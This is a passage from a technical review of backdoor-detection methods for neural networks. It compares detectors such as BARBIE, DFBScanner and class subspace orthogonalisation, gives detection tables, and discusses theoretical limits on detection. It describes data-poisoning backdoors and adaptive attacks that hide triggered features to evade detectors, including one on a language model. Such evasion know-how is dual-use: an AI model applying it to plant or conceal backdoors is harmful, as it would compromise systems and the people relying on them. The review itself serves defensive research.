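| BppAttack, TinyImageNet | 0.765 | 0.998 | 0.707 | 0.954 | 0.999 (DDE) |

Among the methods that test single pictures, functional attribution is clearly the best against these two attacks. It averages 0.92 over the eight rows, compared with 0.74 for TeCo and 0.68 for STRIP. Its advantage over defences that act on the model is much less certain. DDE averages 0.95 on the same rows, even though it ran with default settings while the three input detectors each got the threshold that maximised their rating. A real defender couldn't choose that threshold without knowing which pictures carry the trigger.

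Detection clearly fails for BppAttack on TinyImageNet. The best overall variant scored 0.765, and the two variants based on ordinary correlation scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing. The grouped version reached 0.998, so the losses did contain enough information to detect the attack. But nearly half of the test pictures carried the trigger, which gave this version thousands of similar cases to group. It might do worse if an attacker used the trigger only once or twice.

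The method also needs a well-established backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, its average rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older defence, although weak backdoors also limit how high the rating can go.

Processing 12,000 pictures with 2,000 weight samples took about 25 minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 120 milliseconds per picture. TeCo takes 64 milliseconds and STRIP takes 3. On a Blend model, 250 samples worked nearly as well and cut the time to about 15 milliseconds. The weight samples do not depend on the test picture, so a defender could store and reuse them. For a network with 11 million weights, 250 copies would take up about 11 gigabytes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this one to confirm its alarms.

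The trusted pictures have to be clean. When 5% of them carried the same Blend trigger as the test pictures, the area under the curve for one variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The area under the curve is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one.

The best evidence that functional attribution still works when an attacker hides the backdoor's features comes from a language model. During training, an extra loss pushed the features of triggered inputs towards those of clean ones. Four feature-based detectors then reached areas under the curve between 0.37 and 0.91, while functional attribution reached 1.00. However, the attacker had trained against a feature-based detector, and the training did not penalise unusual loss correlations. An attacker who knew about functional attribution might add such a penalty.

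### SCALE-UP, TeCo and TED

SCALE-UP is one of three other recent input detectors that depend on more specific assumptions. It multiplies all the pixel values and assumes that a trigger keeps its effect while predictions for ordinary pictures change. BppAttack's trigger might survive this, since multiplying by a whole number moves each of the 32 levels to another of those levels or to the maximum. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not include SCALE-UP in their comparison.

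TeCo corrupts the picture in several ways and relies on triggered pictures withstanding some kinds of corruption much better than others. This pattern evidently does not hold for WaNet on CIFAR-10, where TeCo scored 0.500, but TeCo did well against BppAttack on TinyImageNet.

TED compares an input with clean ones at every layer of the network. It relies on triggered inputs taking an unusual path through the layers, even if their final features look normal. In the language-model test with hidden features, TED was the best of the four feature-based detectors, with an area of 0.91.

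### Class subspace orthogonalisation

A buyer would rather identify a backdoored model before using it. Detectors such as Neural Cleanse and MMBD compute a number for each class and look for an outlier. This fails if the backdoor is weak, or if a clean class has features so distinctive that it stands out as much as the target class.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (December 2025) proposes preventing a detector's search from using a class's own features, a change that works with several existing detectors. Every class's own features contribute to its score, but the trigger adds only to the target class's score. With those features excluded, the target class should be the only one with a high score.

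Suppose a simple classifier uses three features: wings, webbed feet and the trigger. It scores "airplane" with weights of 4, 0 and 2, and "frog" with weights of 0, 5 and 0. A detector that looks for the feature vector of length 1 with the highest score finds √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5, for "airplane" and 5 for "frog", so the clean class, "frog", looks more suspicious. If the search can't use wings for "airplane" or webbed feet for "frog", the highest scores become 2 for "airplane" and 0 for "frog".

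In a deep network, the features of a class are harder to identify. For each class, the method learns a mask that keeps the features the classifier needs to recognise clean examples, using ten pictures per class. It then searches for an input z that maximises

(score for class t − highest other score) − λ × C(z)

where C(z) is the average similarity between the features of z and the masked features of clean pictures from class t. Negative similarities count as zero. The first part is MMBD's original objective. Classes also share features, since dogs, cats and horses all have legs, so the penalty can only approximate the clean separation in the example.

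The researchers tested ten backdoored and ten clean models in each setting and ran each detector five times on every model. A detection counted only if it named the correct target class. They kept poisoning rates close to the lowest that produced a strong backdoor, which were 5% for WaNet and 1% for BppAttack. CSO refers to their addition, and TinyImageNet here means a 40-class subset.

| Dataset | Detector | WaNet detected | BppAttack detected | False alarms on clean models |
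|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse with CSO | 54% | 18% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMBD | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMBD with CSO | 88% | 36% | 4% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 72% | 100% | 38% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse with CSO | 78% | 100% | 26% |
| GTSRB | MMBD | 88% | 100% | 24% |
| GTSRB | MMBD with CSO | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| TinyImageNet | Neural Cleanse | 38% | 30% | 90% |
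| TinyImageNet | Neural Cleanse with CSO | 36% | 44% | 72% |
| TinyImageNet | MMBD | 100% | 62% | 22% |
| TinyImageNet | MMBD with CSO | 100% | 100% | 12% |

MMBD already detected WaNet well, and adding suppression of class features mainly reduces false alarms. For BppAttack, the addition also improved detection, but on CIFAR-10 it still missed almost two thirds of the cases. One likely reason is that BppAttack's triggered pictures resemble the target class in the features being suppressed, so suppression probably removes part of the attack's signal too. In a late layer, their average similarity to the target class was 0.63, compared with 0.73 among clean pictures of that class. For BadNets, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56.

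Detection also depends on how many classes the trigger affects. When the trigger was meant for a single source class on CIFAR-10, MMBD with CSO detected 20% of the WaNet models and 36% of the BppAttack models. Each percentage is based on only ten models, so small differences between them mean little.

Adaptive-Blend seemed a particular threat to MMBD with CSO, which assumes that trigger features differ from ordinary ones. The detector nevertheless caught 98% of Adaptive-Blend cases, on models where the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time. Evidently, a search of the trained model could still find the shortcut to the target class even though the attack reduced the separation between training images.

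The researchers also designed an adaptive attack whose trigger contains features of the target class, so that suppressing those features should suppress the trigger too. The detection rate stayed at 90% or higher, even when the trigger was strong enough for a person to see. Another attack poisoned pictures from one source class and added the trigger to correctly labelled pictures from other classes, much like Tang and colleagues' cover images. For a BadNets trigger, this lowered the detection rate from 96% to 70%, and using more of these correctly labelled pictures lowered it further.

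### BARBIE

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses features differently, by measuring how strongly one feature vector dominates another. It does this because adaptive attacks can bring triggered features closer to clean ones, but the triggered features still have to change the model's answer.

Let v_b and v_k be feature vectors from a middle layer that lead to the answers b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest share β of v_k that changes the answer from b to k when the rest of the network receives the mixture

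(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

Suppose the rest of the network is linear, v_b puts b ahead of k by 6 points, and v_k puts k ahead of b by 4. The answer changes from b to k when 6(1 − β) = 4β, so the score is β = 0.6. If a trigger made v_b put b ahead by 16 points, the score would be 0.8.

An ordinary patch trigger produces unusually high scores for the target class, but in a preliminary test, both Adaptive-Patch and Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack produced unusually low ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to triggered features that work only with particular pictures. The detector therefore checks for both abnormally high and abnormally low scores.

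BARBIE needs no images. For each class, an optimiser constructs one feature vector that produces that class and a second that also suppresses the other classes, which should exaggerate any trigger features. BARBIE then computes the competition score for every ordered pair of classes, 90 in all for CIFAR-10. It compares the individual scores, their averages and their overall distribution with the ranges found in clean models, and treats a model outside those ranges as suspicious.

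The defender has to supply those clean models. The main experiments used 60 of them (30% of 200), all with the same design and training dataset as the suspect model. A model-sharing platform might have them, but an ordinary buyer usually would not. The table shows the share of Adaptive-Blend models that each detector found. ABS looks for single neurons that can change the label.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | ABS | BARBIE | BARBIE's false alarms |
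|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.4% | 75.3% | 100% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 3.7% |
| Imagenette | 11.4% | 35.0% | 100% | 3.6% |
| GTSRB | 31.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 38.8% | 100% | 5.3% |
| TinyImageNet | – | 0.6% | 100% | 5.5% |

BARBIE needed only clean models to set its limits, while the other two detectors also used backdoored models. The experiments did not include WaNet or BppAttack. The closest attack tested was the input-aware one, which also varies its trigger from image to image. BARBIE detected at least 99.9% of the models backdoored this way on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and GTSRB.

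The low false-alarm rates depend on how far the defender widens the normal range. Without widening, false alarms rose to between 16% and 22%. Zhang and colleagues chose a different amount of widening for each dataset, and a defender without backdoored examples would have trouble telling whether the range was too wide. When they used clean models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to set the limits for CIFAR-10 models, average detection fell to 78.7% over 12 older attacks, with 5.7% false alarms.

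In two adaptive attacks on BARBIE, the attacker controlled training and knew how the detector worked. One attack pulled triggered features towards the clean features of the target class. The other scattered the triggered features so the optimiser could not construct a typical example. BARBIE still detected at least 99.7% of the models. Neither attack directly penalised abnormal competition scores, and one that did would be a harder test.

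### Attacks related to Wasserstein Backdoor

BARBIE and class subspace orthogonalisation were both tested on attacks built on the same idea as Wasserstein Backdoor, but not on Wasserstein Backdoor itself. One such attack, DRUPE, targets pretrained encoders, which are networks that supply features to other classifiers, and reduces the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean features. BARBIE detected 74.4% of the DRUPE models in one setting and 86.0% in another, with a false alarm rate just under 6%. In a separate test, MMBD detected 4% on its own and 60% with class subspace orthogonalisation added.

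Adversarial Embedding, from which Wasserstein Backdoor took the idea of penalising unusual features, was even harder to detect. MMBD alone found none of these models, and MMBD with CSO found 40%. Controlling the features during training therefore still seems to help an attacker more than Adaptive-Blend's data manipulation does, at least against MMBD with CSO.

### A detector that reads only the last layer

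BARBIE's running time grows quickly with the number of classes because it compares every pair of classes. Computing the scores took 1.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 93 seconds on GTSRB. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report that BARBIE needs over five hours for a model with 200 classes. Their detector, DFBScanner, takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor because it reads only the weights and biases of the last layer.

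The reasoning starts with how that layer learns. When a network trains on a triggered picture with features f and target class t, the gradient for the weights of that class is

(p − 1)f

where p is the probability the network currently gives to class t. Early in training p is small, so each step moves the weights strongly towards f. The network may also raise the bias of the target class, a constant that it adds to that class's score. DFBScanner combines several measures of such changes and compares the result with what is normal for clean models.

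BppAttack shows why a single measure is not enough. In one network design, the target class had the largest weights and bias. In another, a PreActResNet18, the target class's weights were not noticeably larger, but their distribution had a longer tail at the low end.

Yu and colleagues report a detection rate of 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.95% in tests on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 kinds of trigger. These overall figures are limited evidence about any one stealthy attack. If all 20 triggers were equally common and every miss involved the same one, the detector would find only about 44% of the models with that trigger.

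### Why no detector can catch every backdoor

Each of these detectors assumes something about how a backdoor affects a network. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether a detector could work without such assumptions.

In this model, an attacker replaces a share γ of the N training samples, each an image with its label, and a standard procedure then trains the network. Clean samples follow a distribution P₀, and poisoned samples follow P_b. The detector must determine whether the training data contained poison. Both cases are equally likely, so guessing is wrong half the time.

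A buyer has only the model and some clean samples. Pichler and colleagues also considered a detector that has the complete training data, and a stronger one that also knows the clean distribution P₀ exactly. If the stronger detector cannot succeed, a buyer with less information cannot either.

They required the two distributions to be clearly different. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of samples, and it is 1 if they never overlap. The theorem covers all pairs with a distance of at least 1 − β. If there are |X| possible samples, a detector can keep its error at or below α for every such pair only if

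N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

With infinitely many possible samples, no finite training set is large enough for a detector to do better than guessing on every pair. With a million possible samples and α and β both at 0.1, the training set size N must be at least about 400. But there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 pictures, even without counting labels, so the same formula gives a minimum N with about 3,700 digits, while the actual training set has 50,000 pictures.

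Suppose clean samples are equally likely to be any of a million pictures, and the attacker secretly selects 100,000 of these and draws all the training data from them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.9, but a detector that doesn't know which pictures were selected receives a list of different pictures in both cases, until the list is long enough for repeats to reveal the attack. That takes several hundred pictures, and the number grows with the square root of the size of the selection.

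The theorem requires the detector to work for every clean distribution and every sufficiently different poisoned one, whereas real photographs are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible pictures. The definition also does not require the poisoned samples to plant a working backdoor, as the secret selection in the example shows. Detecting working backdoors in ordinary photographs is therefore an easier problem. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific settings, but conclude that a detector must know or assume something about the attacker.

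They also built an example of an attacker who exploits such an assumption. The detector projects two-dimensional data onto one line and tests whether the distribution looks normal. The attacker, who knows the line, shifts the poisoned points so that their projections keep the same distribution. With half of the 150 samples poisoned, the test raised no alarm, although the poison changed what a classifier would learn. Wasserstein Backdoor similarly matches clean and triggered features along the weight vectors of the last layer.

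A detector that knows both P₀ and P_b is in a much better position. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the most powerful rule for this case. It compares how probable the data are under each explanation:

flag if P₁(data) / P₀(data) exceeds a threshold, with P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀ for each sample

No other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more backdoors. Even this rule has an error of at least

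½ − (γN/2) × TV(P₀, P_b)

where TV is the total variation distance. With 150 expected poisoned samples and a distance of only 0.001, the error is at least 42.5%, which is little better than guessing. If the distance is large, the rule can work very well, but only someone who already knows the attacker's trigger can apply it. Practical detectors have to replace P_b with an assumption, such as an unusually small mask or a loss that does not move with those of trusted pictures.

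### False alarms on clean models

Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, without reporting false alarms on clean ones. The three newer model detectors do report these false alarms. The ratings for functional attribution include clean pictures that it wrongly rejects, but only in backdoored models.

False alarms matter because most models are probably clean. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor. At BARBIE's rates for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, the platform would find all 100 but also flag about 360 clean models. At DFBScanner's overall rates, it would find 97 and flag 94 clean models. At the rates of MMBD with CSO for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, it would find 36 and flag almost 400 clean models.
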